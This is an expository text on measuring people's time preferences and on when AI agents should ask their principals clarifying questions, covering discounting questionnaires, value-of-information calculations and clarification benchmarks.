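If an agent can't infer enough about its principal's time preference from its records, it can ask the principal questions or offer choices, which researchers call elicitation. Since the early 1980s, most researchers have offered people a choice between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. Cohen and colleagues found 222 papers that estimate how people discount, and more than 60 per cent of them used such choices. The questions are easy to explain and take a few minutes. Turning the answers into a discount rate is harder, because the same answers fit very different rates depending on what the researcher assumes about the person.

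### Price lists

A price list is a column of choices on one page. Each row offers $100 today or a larger sum in a year, and the larger sum starts at $105 and rises by $5 per row. A person who takes the $100 in every row up to $120 but waits for $125 or more needs a return of between 20 and 25 per cent. The person's implied annual rate is the interest rate that best fits a set of such choices.

For delays other than a year, the researcher has to compound to get an annual rate, and short delays can produce implausibly high ones. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a person is indifferent between $20 today and $30 in a week. At that weekly return, a dollar would grow to about $1.4 billion in a year, and nobody discounts next year that steeply. The person may want a few dollars for the bother of waiting at all, whether for a week or a year.

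Price lists also confuse some people. *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2012) reports that 10 to 50 per cent of subjects in standard experiments switch more than once in a given list, so no single rate fits their answers. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, prevented this with a sliding bar that allows only one switch. The bar guarantees an estimate, but it also hides evidence that someone misunderstood the question.

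The way researchers ask the question also changes the result. Instead of offering rows, they can ask people to fill in the later sum they would value as much as the earlier one. Cohen and colleagues report that people who fill in the sum usually appear more patient than people who choose between fixed options, but that the choices better predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Discount rates also differ widely between groups. One price-list study found an average of 28 per cent a year among Danish residents, and another found 16 per cent a month, or nearly 500 per cent a year when compounded, among people on low and middle incomes.

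### Kirby's 27 questions

Psychologists more often use a questionnaire that Kris Kirby, Nancy Petry and Warren Bickel published in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (1999). It has 27 choices between a sum now and a larger sum after one week to six months. The researchers gave each participant a one-in-six chance of receiving the reward they had chosen on one randomly selected question.

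The scoring assumes the hyperbolic discount function, 1/(1 + kt), with t in days. Each question then has a value of k at which a person would be indifferent:

k = (later sum ÷ immediate sum − 1) ÷ days of delay

For $19 now or $25 in 53 days, k is 0.006. A person discounts more steeply than that if they take the $19 and less steeply if they wait. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* describes the 27 questions as nine groups of three, each group sharing one k but using different sums and delays. The values of k run from about 0.00016 ($54 now or $55 in 117 days) to 0.25 ($11 now or $30 in a week), and each is roughly 2.5 times the one before. A person's score lies between the highest k at which they took the money now and the lowest k at which they waited. Researchers usually calculate separate scores for small, medium and large sums and then average the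 three.

The questionnaire is a robust way to rank people. *Addictive use of digital devices in young children* reports a correlation of −0.98 between the share of questions in which a participant chose to wait and the logarithm of k, so an agent could simply count the patient answers and lose almost no information. Some people answer too erratically to score, and researchers commonly exclude participants if no single k fits at least 80 per cent of their choices. An agent can't exclude its principal, but it can treat erratic answers as a reason not to rely on the score.

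The questionnaire is much less suitable for decisions beyond six months. Suppose a principal is indifferent between $19 now and $25 in 53 days. With k = 0.006, the hyperbolic formula values a dollar in two years at 19 cents, while an exponential curve that fits the same answer values it at about 2 cents. The questionnaire has no delays long enough to show which is more accurate, so an agent that used either figure for a house deposit would be relying on the formula rather than anything the principal had said.

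### Why $125 may not be worth 1.25 times $100

The calculations so far assume linear utility, meaning that $125 is 1.25 times as good as $100. Most economists think each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If so, a person may choose $100 now over $120 in a year partly because the extra $20 adds little utility, and a researcher who assumes linear utility will mistake this for impatience.

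Take a person who is indifferent between $100 now and $125 in a year. If ρ is the annual discount rate and u is utility, then

u(100) = u(125) / (1 + ρ)

The same answer implies different discount rates depending on the utility function assumed. With linear utility, 1 + ρ is 125/100, and the rate is 25 per cent. If utility is the square root of money, 1 + ρ is √125/√100, or 11.18/10, and the rate is 11.8 per cent.

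This calculation also assumes that the person spends the payment on the day it arrives and has nothing else to spend. Suppose they would spend $50 that day anyway. The payment then raises their utility from √50 to √150 now, or from √50 to √175 in a year, and the rate is 19.0 per cent. If they would spend $1,000 anyway, the rate is 24.3 per cent, because the payment is a small addition and the utility curve is nearly straight over such a small range. The agent therefore needs to know both the shape of the principal's utility curve and whether the principal thinks of a windfall as a separate treat or as a small addition to a larger budget.

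One remedy is to measure the curve separately with gambles, since a person who gains less from each extra dollar should also avoid risk. Steffen Andersen and colleagues did this with Danish subjects in 2008. Andreoni and Sprenger report that allowing for curvature lowered the Andersen team's estimate of the discount rate from 25.1 to 10.1 per cent a year. But the correction works only if the curve measured with gambles also describes how people value sure payments at later dates.

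### Splitting money between two dates

Andreoni and Sprenger measured the curve without gambles by letting people divide money between two dates, a method they call a convex time budget. In each decision, a subject split 100 tokens between the dates. A token might be worth 16 cents on the sooner date and 20 cents on the later one. A person with linear utility should put every token on whichever date's payment they value more, but a person who gets less from each extra dollar will want some money on both dates.

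The size and the movement of the split reveal two different things. Suppose utility is money to the power α, and D is the share of value that survives the delay. Ignoring other spending, the best split satisfies

sooner money ÷ later money = (D × (1 + r))^(1/(α − 1))

where r is the return for waiting. Say a subject puts 50 tokens on the sooner date when sooner tokens are worth 16 cents, giving $8 sooner and $10 later. When sooner tokens are worth 19 cents, the subject moves to 54, giving $10.26 sooner and $9.20 later. The return has dropped from 25 per cent to about 5, and the split has changed only modestly, which implies a strongly curved utility with α near 0.5. Substituting this back into the formula gives D of about 0.9, so a reward loses about a tenth of its value over the delay.

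Andreoni and Sprenger put 45 of these decisions to 97 students. They estimated a discount rate of about 30 per cent a year and an α of 0.92, which is close to linear. For the person who is indifferent between $100 and $125, an α of 0.92 would lower the rate only from 25 to about 23 per cent. Andersen and colleagues had found an α of 0.26 from gambles. When Andreoni and Sprenger also gave their students gambles, the curvature estimates from the two methods were unrelated. An agent that uses a risk questionnaire to correct for curvature may therefore correct by far too much.

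About 70 per cent of answers put every token on one date, and 36 of the 97 students never split their tokens, so for them the method gave little more information than a price list. Forty-five decisions are also too many for an assistant to ask of a busy principal. *On Measuring Time Preferences* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger, 2013) compared convex budgets with a combination of price lists for delay and for risk, and found that convex budgets predicted new choices better. Cohen and colleagues caution that the new choices asked people to state an amount, which resembles dividing tokens more than choosing from a list.

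### Choosing between periods of years

A third approach removes utility from the calculation. Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting health and money*, interviewed 505 people aged 30 to 50 in the Paris region and asked them to imagine a 20 per cent rise in purchasing power that would last for only part of the next 20 years. A 40-year-old, for example, first chose between having it from age 40 to 50 and from 50 to 60. Someone who chose the earlier decade then chose between 40 to 45 and 45 to 60, and the program kept adjusting the boundary until the two periods seemed equally good.

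In the example that the researchers give, the boundary settles at 43.5. Let W be the total weight of the years before the boundary and V the total weight of the years after it, with u(high) and u(low) as the utility of a year with and without the extra money. Indifference means that

W × u(high) + V × u(low) = W × u(low) + V × u(high)

which is true only if W equals V, whatever the two utilities are. The next three and a half years therefore count for as much as the sixteen and a half after them, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 19 per cent a year. Further questions can divide each period again and trace the whole discount curve.

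The median discount rate for money was 6.5 per cent, close to market interest rates and far below most price-list estimates. A person with that rate would put the boundary about seven years ahead. The median for health was lower. The method suits an agent that has to plan over decades, because the questions cover 20 years.

This method is too coarse to be useful for short delays. The interviewers used whole years because pilot subjects struggled with months, and a boundary at 44.5 instead of 43.5 would have lowered the rate in the example from 19 to 14 per cent. Some people always chose the earlier period, which implies a rate above 69 per cent but doesn't show how far above. All the choices were hypothetical, and it isn't easy to imagine being 20 per cent better off between the ages of 52 and 60.

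### Rating one's own patience

The quickest method is to ask people how patient they are. Armin Falk and colleagues ran the Global Preference Survey with 80,000 people in 76 countries. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were to give something up today to benefit more in the future. The researchers combined this rating with five hypothetical choices between money today and money in a year. Cohen and colleagues note that Falk's team picked the questions for how well they predicted choices in experiments, and that the resulting measure predicts saving.

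A self-rating of patience avoids calculations involving interest and utility curvature, but an agent can't convert it into a discount rate. A principal who answers "7" says they are fairly patient, probably compared with people they know. The agent can't infer from that answer whether they would prefer $100 now or $125 in a year.

### What else changes the answers

Someone who doubts that a later payment will arrive gives the same answers as someone who is impatient. If a person thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the $125 will never arrive, it is worth $112.50 to them on average, and half of the apparent 25 per cent discount rate reflects doubt rather than impatience. Effort can also look like impatience, because a person who can take cash on the spot but must come back to collect the later sum may demand extra for the trip.

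Andreoni and Sprenger took unusual care to remove both problems. Every payment, even one due the same day, went to the student's locked campus mailbox in an envelope that the student had addressed. Each student received $5 on each date whatever they chose, so putting all the tokens on one date didn't spare them a second cheque. Each student also got a professor's business card and an invitation to call if the money didn't arrive. In a follow-up survey, 97 percent said they had trusted that they would be paid.

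Under these conditions, the students showed no present bias (the estimate of β was 1.004). When the researchers added payment risk in a later experiment, a hyperbolic pattern appeared. Some of the present bias in earlier studies may therefore have been distrust about payment. But even the earliest payments were cheques delivered to a mailbox, which the students could not spend for a few hours, and temptation may need a more immediate reward.

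Outside interest rates matter because, by Fisher's argument, a person who can borrow and lend freely should give answers that imply the market rate, however patient they are. In the surveys that Krupka and Stephens analysed, implied rates rose by 35 percentage points within two years, which they attribute to inflation and household finances. Cohen and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people could have a cheque immediately or a larger one in two weeks. More than half of those who chose the immediate cheque waited over two weeks to cash it, so they were probably not in a hurry to spend the money.

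People demand a much higher rate of return to wait for small sums than for large ones, although curved utility would predict the opposite. An agent that learns a principal's discount rate from $20 choices will therefore overestimate their impatience about $20,000.

The wording of a question also affects how patiently people choose. They choose more patiently when the question gives a calendar date ("on 3 June") instead of an interval ("in three months"), and when the sooner option includes what they give up ("$10 today and $0 next week"). They also demand more to delay something they already expect than they would pay to receive it earlier. An agent that writes its own questions can therefore accidentally push its principal towards either answer, and should at least use the same wording for any answers it compares.

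Cohen and colleagues find little evidence that real and hypothetical payments give systematically different discount rates, although most of the comparisons are small. In one of them, the two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.92. An assistant can therefore ask about hypothetical payments without losing much accuracy.

### Adaptive questioning

A fixed questionnaire wastes questions whose answers are already predictable. Someone who has just turned down $150 in a year will almost certainly turn down $110, so asking about $110 adds little. Adaptive methods choose each question based on the earlier answers. Statisticians call the general approach adaptive design optimisation. Toubia, Johnson and colleagues (2013) developed a version for time preference, known as DEEP, in *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*.

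The program starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of the person's discount rate and present bias. It also assumes that people make mistakes, and that they make more of them when two options are nearly equal in value. It then calculates which question should give the most information on average, asks it, and uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the values that fit the answer. It chooses each later question the same way, using the updated probabilities.

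As a simplified example, suppose an agent thinks its principal's discount rate is equally likely to be 5, 15, 30 or 60 per cent a year, and that nine times in ten the principal picks the option they really prefer.

| | 5% | 15% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Principal waits for $122 instead of taking $100 now | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Principal takes $100 now over $110 | 8 | 75 | 8 | 8 |
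| Principal waits for $120 instead of taking $100 now | 10 | 88 | 1 | 1 |

The agent starts at $122 because that sum splits the four possible rates evenly. A question about $104 would be useless, since all four kinds of principal should refuse it. After the first answer, the main uncertainty is between 5 and 15 per cent, so the agent tries $110. The second answer also fits the two higher rates, so the agent checks whether the first answer was a mistake by asking about roughly the original sum again. A simple halving method would have ruled out 30 and 60 per cent after the first answer and could not have recovered if that answer was wrong.

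The agent also needs a rule for when to stop asking. It can ask a fixed number of questions, or stop when the probabilities are concentrated enough for the decision. If this principal is considering an offer that returns 25 per cent a year, the agent can stop after the third answer, because there is a 98 per cent probability that the principal's discount rate is low enough that they should accept.

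The number of questions needed depends on how often people make mistakes. If they made none, five well-chosen questions would divide the range of Kirby's k into 32 parts and estimate k to within about 26 per cent. Real people do make mistakes, so more questions are needed. *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, a guide from the UBC Sauder business school, gives DEEP's length as 20 choices. In an online experiment by Toubia and colleagues, people finished in about three minutes on average. DEEP predicted their later choices as well as a price list did and took significantly less time. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* describes a similar method that was about twice as accurate as established ones in simulations.

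DEEP estimates everyone's preferences together and pulls each person's estimate towards the average. This improves accuracy when there are few answers, but it also means that after two or three questions, an assistant's estimate of its principal's discount rate mostly reflects other people's preferences. Adaptive questions also don't solve the curvature problem. Toubia and colleagues assumed linear utility in their experiment, so a person who is indifferent between $100 now and $125 later would still get a rate near 25 per cent, but after fewer questions.

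### How stable the answers are

Researchers check stability by asking the same people again and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means everyone keeps their place in the ranking, and 0 means the first score gives no information about the second. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that a person in the more patient half of the group is still in that half the second time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

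| Measure | Time between tests | Correlation | Still in the patient half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirby's discount rate | 5 weeks | 0.77 | 78% |
| Kirby's discount rate | 1 year | 0.71 | 75% |
| Switching point in a price list | 1 year | 0.44 | 65% |
| Present bias (β) from price lists | 1 year | 0.36 | 62% |
| Discount factor (δ) from price lists | 1 year | 0.25 | 58% |

Kirby's own figures, quoted in *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments*, are at the high end. Others have found less stability with the same questionnaire. *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, for example, reports a correlation of 0.51. The price-list figures come from a study of people on low and middle incomes, which Cohen and colleagues describe. In that study, the raw switching points were more stable than the β and δ calculated from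 them, probably because β and δ each depend on several answers and include the errors in all of them.

Low correlations could reflect careless answers or real changes in patience. Wiegand, Michael Kuhn and Steven Holloway tried to distinguish the two by surveying students at the University of Oregon seven times in twelve weeks. The students chose between tickets for an earlier and a later $300 prize draw. They became less patient on average, a trend that random errors would not produce. The same individuals changed, so the trend didn't come from patient students dropping out. The researchers doubt that the trend would continue for years, and suggest that it may be specific to these students or result from answering the same questions repeatedly.

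Such changes can pass for present bias. The principal in the earlier example chose $110 in thirteen months over $100 in twelve, and a year later wanted the $100. The standard explanation is that the $100 had become immediate, but the principal may also have become less patient about everything. To find out, the agent would have to know how the principal would have chosen a year earlier between $100 that day and $110 a month later. If they would have waited then but won't now, their patience has changed. In the Oregon data, changes of this kind explained 72 per cent of the inconsistency between the students' plans and their later choices. When patience has changed, devices that stop people from giving in to temptation, such as locked savings accounts, could do harm by holding people to preferences they no longer have.

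### What measured patience predicts

Answers to questions about money only weakly predict what a person does. Cohen and colleagues report a study by Christopher Chabris and others of 20 relationships between measured discount rates and behaviours such as saving, gambling, paying late fees, exercising and smoking. The discount rate explained a median of 0.5 per cent of the variation. With a relationship that weak, knowing that someone is in the more patient half of the group raises the chance that they are also in the upper half for a behaviour such as exercise from 50 to about 52 per cent. Age, sex and education predicted behaviour no better. When the researchers combined the behaviours into an index, the discount rate explained about 10 per cent of the variation, as one would expect if patience has a small influence on many decisions and luck and circumstances have a larger influence on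 each.

Present bias is more informative about borrowing than the general discount rate is. Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger found that present-biased people were more likely to hold credit card debt, while the general discount rate had no association with debt.

Differences between groups can be larger. *Delayed Reward Discounting and Addictive Behavior* (MacKillop et al., 2011) combined 64 comparisons between people with addictive behaviour and controls, and found a small average difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Leaving out large studies that used only a few self-report questions raised the difference to 0.58, which means the average person in the addiction group discounts more steeply than about 72 per cent of controls. In the study that introduced Kirby's questionnaire, people addicted to heroin had discount rates twice those of controls. None of these comparisons shows whether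 impatience leads to addiction or addiction makes people need money sooner.

Answers to a single question sometimes predict a group's later outcomes surprisingly well. In a Swedish study of about 12,000 people, researchers asked 13-year-olds whether they would prefer the equivalent of $130 now or $1,300 in five years. The 13 per cent who preferred the money now were giving up a return of 58 per cent a year, and as a group they went on to have lower earnings, less education and more early deaths. Such an answer is much weaker evidence about an agent's one principal than about a population, since many of the children who chose the money now must have done perfectly well.

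### Asking once and storing the answer

When an agent asks a question about time preference, it should save the principal's choice along with the date, the exact wording, the sums and delays, and whether the money was real. A discount rate saved alone, such as "25 per cent", leaves out most of what the agent needs to interpret it. With the full record, the agent can recalculate the rate if it learns more about the principal's attitude to money, and combine the answer with later ones. Notes about the principal's savings and debts at the time also help, since these affect the answer.

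The stored estimate should be a range that widens with time. With a one-year correlation of 0.44, a principal who scored well above average last year will probably still score above average, but the expected gap is less than half as large. An agent that keeps treating the old score as exact will be overconfident, especially about principals whose first answers were extreme.

The agent should also apply the answer only to decisions like the one in the question. If it applied 25 per cent a year to the retirement savings from the first example, the fund's expected $152,200 in thirty years would be worth about $188 today, and the agent would conclude that the principal should spend the $20,000 now. The principal only said that they would want $125 next year in place of $100 today. These instruments also don't show when the principal will need the money. A principal could give the same answers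 to all 27 of Kirby's questions whether they planned to buy a house in two years or in ten.

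## When to ask, when to infer and when to assume

An agent that doesn't know its principal's horizon can search the records for it, ask, or assume one and get on with the task. The burden of a question is mostly the principal's time and the annoyance of an interruption. The agent should ask when the loss it expects from acting on its best guess is greater than that burden. If the answer might not settle the matter, the agent should count only the part of the loss that the answer would remove on average, which decision theorists call the expected value of information.

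### What a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for language model agents. The agent starts with a belief b, which gives a probability to each thing the principal might want. V(b) is the average result of the best action under that belief. For each possible answer y to a question q, the agent works out what it would then believe, b_y, and how good its best action would then be. The value of the question is

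VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it. It then updates its belief and repeats the calculation, and it acts once no remaining question is worth asking.

Here is the calculation for the $20,000 case, with invented figures. The agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the principal needs the money for a house in two years, and a 40 per cent chance that it is for retirement in thirty. If the agent buys the share fund and the principal turns out to need a deposit, the mistake costs $3,000 on average, mainly because the purchase may fall through. If it leaves the money in the savings account and the principal was saving for retirement, the mistake costs $10,000. (That is far less than the $87,000 gap after thirty years, because someone would probably notice before then.)

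Buying the fund loses 0.6 × $3,000, or $1,800, on average. Using the account loses 0.4 × $10,000, or $4,000. Without asking, the agent should therefore choose the fund, even though it thinks the two-year need is more likely. A clear and truthful answer would remove the $1,800 expected loss, so the question is worth up to that much. Answering would take the principal perhaps ten seconds, so the agent should ask.

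Inference can change the value of asking. If the agent finds a meeting with a mortgage broker in the calendar, it might raise the chance of a two-year need to 95 per cent. The account is then the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.05 × $10,000, or $500. This removes most of the reason to ask, but avoiding a $500 loss still justifies a short question. A weaker clue could have made asking more valuable. At 77 per cent, the two investments have about the same expected loss, and the question is worth about $2,300, the maximum with these figures.

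Many agents use a confidence threshold instead, and ask whenever they are less than, say, 90 per cent sure. With the broker's meeting in the calendar, such an agent would not ask, and would give up the $500. If the principal had handed over $200 and the losses shrank in proportion, the same agent would ask if it were 60 per cent sure, although the answer would be worth only $18. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a fixed probability threshold may not give the best decision when other features of the action, such as its stakes, can vary.

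### Noisy answers, reversible mistakes and irrelevant facts

A principal may answer "in a couple of years, maybe" and be wrong. Suppose replies are right 80 per cent of the time. After "soon", the chance that the principal will need the money in two years rises to 86 per cent, and the agent uses the account. After "later", it falls to 27 per cent, and the agent buys the fund. The agent still makes some mistakes, and their expected cost of $1,160 reduces the value of asking from $1,800 to $640. If replies are right 70 per cent of the time, asking is worth $60. Below about 69 per cent, it is worth nothing, because the fund would remain the better choice even after "soon".

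Reversibility matters at least as much. Suppose the principal always reads a monthly statement and can correct either mistake for $100 in fees and lost returns. Choosing the account then loses an average of 0.4 × $100, or $40, and choosing the fund loses $60. The agent should now act on the more likely horizon, and asking a question is worth at most $40. But if the principal reads only half of the statements, half of the mistakes go uncorrected, and the fund is again the better choice, with an average loss of $930.

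Sometimes both horizons lead to the same action. If the principal owes $20,000 on credit cards at 20 per cent, the agent should clear the debt whether the principal is saving for a house in two years or retirement in thirty. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 planning tasks built around the distinction between questions that can change the best plan and questions that can't. In one task, a confectioner is blending sweets and the agent's price list is out of date. Asking for the true price of maltose is useful because it changes the best blend. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so asking for it can't improve the plan.

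The table gives the value of asking about the horizon in each version of the case.

| Situation | Best action without asking | Average loss | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of a two-year need, reliable reply | Fund | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Broker's meeting raises the chance to 95% | Account | $500 | $500 |
| Reply right 80% of the time | Fund | $1,800 | $640 |
| Reply right 70% of the time | Fund | $1,800 | $60 |
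| Principal sure to correct a mistake for $100 | Account | $40 | $40 |
| $200 at stake, not $20,000 | Fund | $18 | $18 |
| Principal owes $20,000 on credit cards | Clear the debt | $0 | $0 |

In the last case, an agent may still have to ask for permission to spend the money on the debt. *Proactive Service Agents* allows for this by treating authorization separately from belief. A question cannot have positive value as information if its answer changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor its authorization, nor the value of any later action.

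The value of one fact can also depend on another. In a vehicle-routing task from Tang and colleagues, a 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference by itself but changes the best plan once the agent knows the day's other restrictions. The date of a house purchase matters much less if the principal has another $50,000 in the bank. An agent that considers questions one at a time can miss two questions that are useful only together.

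### How well language models judge whether to ask

The worked example took the 60 per cent as given, but a real agent has to estimate it. Dong and colleagues prompted a language model to state its probabilities, imagine the possible answers to a question, and restate its probabilities after each one. They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, and compared it with methods whose thresholds they had tuned separately for each task. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It also took the stakes into account. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, and with the same penalty per question, the agent kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after a threshold would have stopped it.

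The method did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. At the highest penalty tested with Gemini, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing would have scored 0. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals. Estimating when a stranger will buy a house is probably more like diagnosing a disease than identifying an animal, and an agent that places too much trust in its own 95 per cent confidence will skip questions that it should ask.

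*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a program that takes into account that the principal may correct the agent afterwards. REVOIR generates several possible meanings of the user's request, then compares the value of asking with the value of acting now and possibly being corrected. When simulated users could correct its answers to ambiguous queries, REVOIR asked fewer questions than the other methods and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections.

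REVOIR also did well in simulated cooking tasks where the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With a few example users in its prompt, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. But it looks only one question ahead, so it could miss the link between the house and the other $50,000.

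Extra reasoning didn't produce the same judgment. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini a standard agent prompt and more reasoning effort, it asked very few questions, and other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they have enough information to give one.

### Letting a language model run the interview

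An agent also has to decide what to ask. Adaptive questionnaires such as DEEP choose well among questions of one fixed kind, but they can't ask about a wedding or a lease. Language models can ask about anything. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used them as interviewers, an approach they call generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They prompted GPT-4 to interview people for five minutes about which articles they liked to read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, or what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented test cases, and then predicted each person's judgments on new cases.

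The study had 388 participants, some of whom wrote a description of their preferences instead of answering questions. The interviews led to better predictions than these descriptions in most comparisons, and yes-or-no questions did so in all of them, although the differences for the bread question could have been due to chance. People found the interviews no more tiring than writing, and often less tiring. Some written descriptions were wrong. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A principal who describes $20,000 as "long-term money" may be just as mistaken, and a test case about a house coming up for sale next year could reveal the mistake.

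OPEN, a system from *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), adds an explicit record of what remains uncertain, which GPT-4 lacked on its own. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter and ranks them. A separate statistical model then picks the most informative comparison between two options, much as DEEP does, and GPT-4 turns that comparison into a question in everyday language. For savings, the question might be whether the principal prefers an account that allows withdrawals at any time or one that grows faster but stays locked for five years.

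Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on news recommendations, with about 40 people in each condition. The comparisons OPEN chose led to better predictions than those GPT-4 chose alone, and OPEN's statistical model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers. GPT-4's wording was necessary too, since people who saw only the raw lists of features gave much less useful answers. People's own rankings of what mattered to them predicted their choices poorly, which is a reason for an agent to offer concrete options instead of asking how important the long term is.

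OPEN chooses questions by expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty, whether or not it would change what the agent does. Suppose a principal is equally likely to retire in any of 16 years, all more than two decades away. Asking which year yields 4 bits of information. Asking whether the $20,000 is for a house or for retirement yields at most 0.97 bits, but only that answer affects where the money should go now. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with two methods designed to reduce uncertainty. Accuracy was similar, but the other methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions with GPT-5.4-mini.

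Later systems address some of OPEN's other limits. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024) searches for the items a person likes best instead of mapping all of their tastes. It gives an example in which GPT-3.5, interviewing on its own, asks the same question twice in a row. *GUIDE* (2026) extends OPEN to free text and to rules that don't fit a set of weights. A time horizon is often a rule of this kind, such as leaving the money alone unless the principal loses their job. *VISTA* (2026) chooses survey questions by how much they should reveal about the answers it needs to predict. It stops when the expected gain from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the first question's.

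Most of the newer tests use simulated people, which can distort the comparison. *BED-LLM* (2025) inferred film tastes from 200 written profiles, with a language model playing each user. Choosing questions statistically led to better recommendations than simple prompting, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model. Real principals also differ from the agent that serves them, so simple prompting may do worse with them than it does in tests where the same kind of model plays both roles.

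### Why models answer too early

Language models often don't ask a question even when it would help. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this results from how developers collect ratings. A rater usually sees a conversation and compares possible next replies. One reply may be a complete answer based on a guess about what the user meant, and another may be a question whose benefit the rater can't yet see. Raters may favour the complete answer, and training then teaches the model to guess.

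Zhang and colleagues propose continuing the conversation before rating a reply. Suppose ten people ask where to put $20,000, six of them for a house and four for retirement. Recommending the savings account straight away satisfies six, while first asking what the money is for can satisfy all ten. They scored replies to factual questions this way, using a model to simulate the users' answers and favouring a direct answer in a tie, and then trained three small models on the scores. Compared with training on ordinary ratings, this improved F1, a measure of how well the models' answers matched the ones users wanted, by 4 to 5 per cent. The models also became about 3 per cent more accurate at judging whether to ask. These gains are modest, and the experiment doesn't show that rating single replies caused the habit in commercial models.

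*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in longer conversations. The researchers wrote 1,020 ambiguous requests, each with a clarifying question, and simulated six kinds of user replying to it. One kind replies precisely, one refuses to clarify, and the other four are vague, off topic, contradictory or factually wrong. In each of the 6,120 dialogues, the model had to choose at every turn between asking and answering. A model should answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and generally ask again after the others.

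The researchers conclude that models tend to answer too early as a conversation goes on. GPT-4.1 made the right choice 78 per cent of the time on the first turn and 56 per cent on the third, and the small Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 87 to 21 per cent. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 all did better on the third turn than on the second.

Some models also asked too often. When the user had replied precisely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the right choice only 37 per cent of the time. When the user had refused to clarify, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the right choice 14.5 per cent of the time and usually asked another question. Training models to ask more would make this worse. Luo and colleagues instead built ClarifyAgent, which tracks the missing details and estimates what kind of user it has. It raised the average accuracy of two small models from 71 and 58 per cent to 88 per cent, though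 the Qwen model became less accurate with precise users.

Newer models still struggle to find the facts that matter. Tang and colleagues gave four of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, planning tasks with some facts missing. A simulated operator knew the missing facts but answered only specific questions. The models' first plans were impossible to carry out in 58 to 98 per cent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 per cent when the models had every fact at the start. The researchers also paired many of the facts that affected the best plan with similar-sounding facts that didn't. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of the similar-sounding ones, so their questions did little to target what would change the plan.

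### When the principal doesn't know either

How useful a question is depends on whether the principal has an answer. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) object that research on clarification assumes an expert user who knows what they want and only has to be asked. Someone buying their first hiking boots can't say how deep the tread should be if they don't know it matters. The researchers argue that people form many preferences during the conversation, and that an agent should help them do so.

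A distinction borrowed from economics groups features by what people need before they can state a preference. For some features, such as price, they only need to be asked. For others they need to see examples, and for a third group they need an explanation. In a study of 25 people imagining that they were shopping for a sweater, nobody could answer directly about all ten features. Participants stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after asking for examples and 75 per cent of the time after explanations. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, so the study doesn't show that these preferences would have lasted.

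CoShop, their benchmark, puts agents in this position. Each simulated shopper has a target item, taken from a real person's purchases or ratings of clothes, films or books, but at first is aware of only a few of the features they care about. The agent has five turns to talk to the shopper, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper chooses one, using only the preferences they are aware of by then. The agent therefore has to find the right item and also leave the shopper able to recognise it.

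Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94 per cent of the time when given the full list of preferences, but when it had to talk to the shopper, the shopper chose the target 28 per cent of the time. No model exceeded 56 per cent in any of the three domains. GPT-5.2 scored 57 per cent on average when shoppers could answer every question and 28 per cent when some features needed examples or explanations. The models typically gave no explanations, and a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm what they had already said. When the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 36 to 46 per cent.

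CoShop only partly captures the objection behind it. Its shoppers have a hidden target from the start, so they discover preferences that the benchmark has already fixed. A person forming a preference might be equally happy with several items, and might end up wanting something else if the agent showed different examples.

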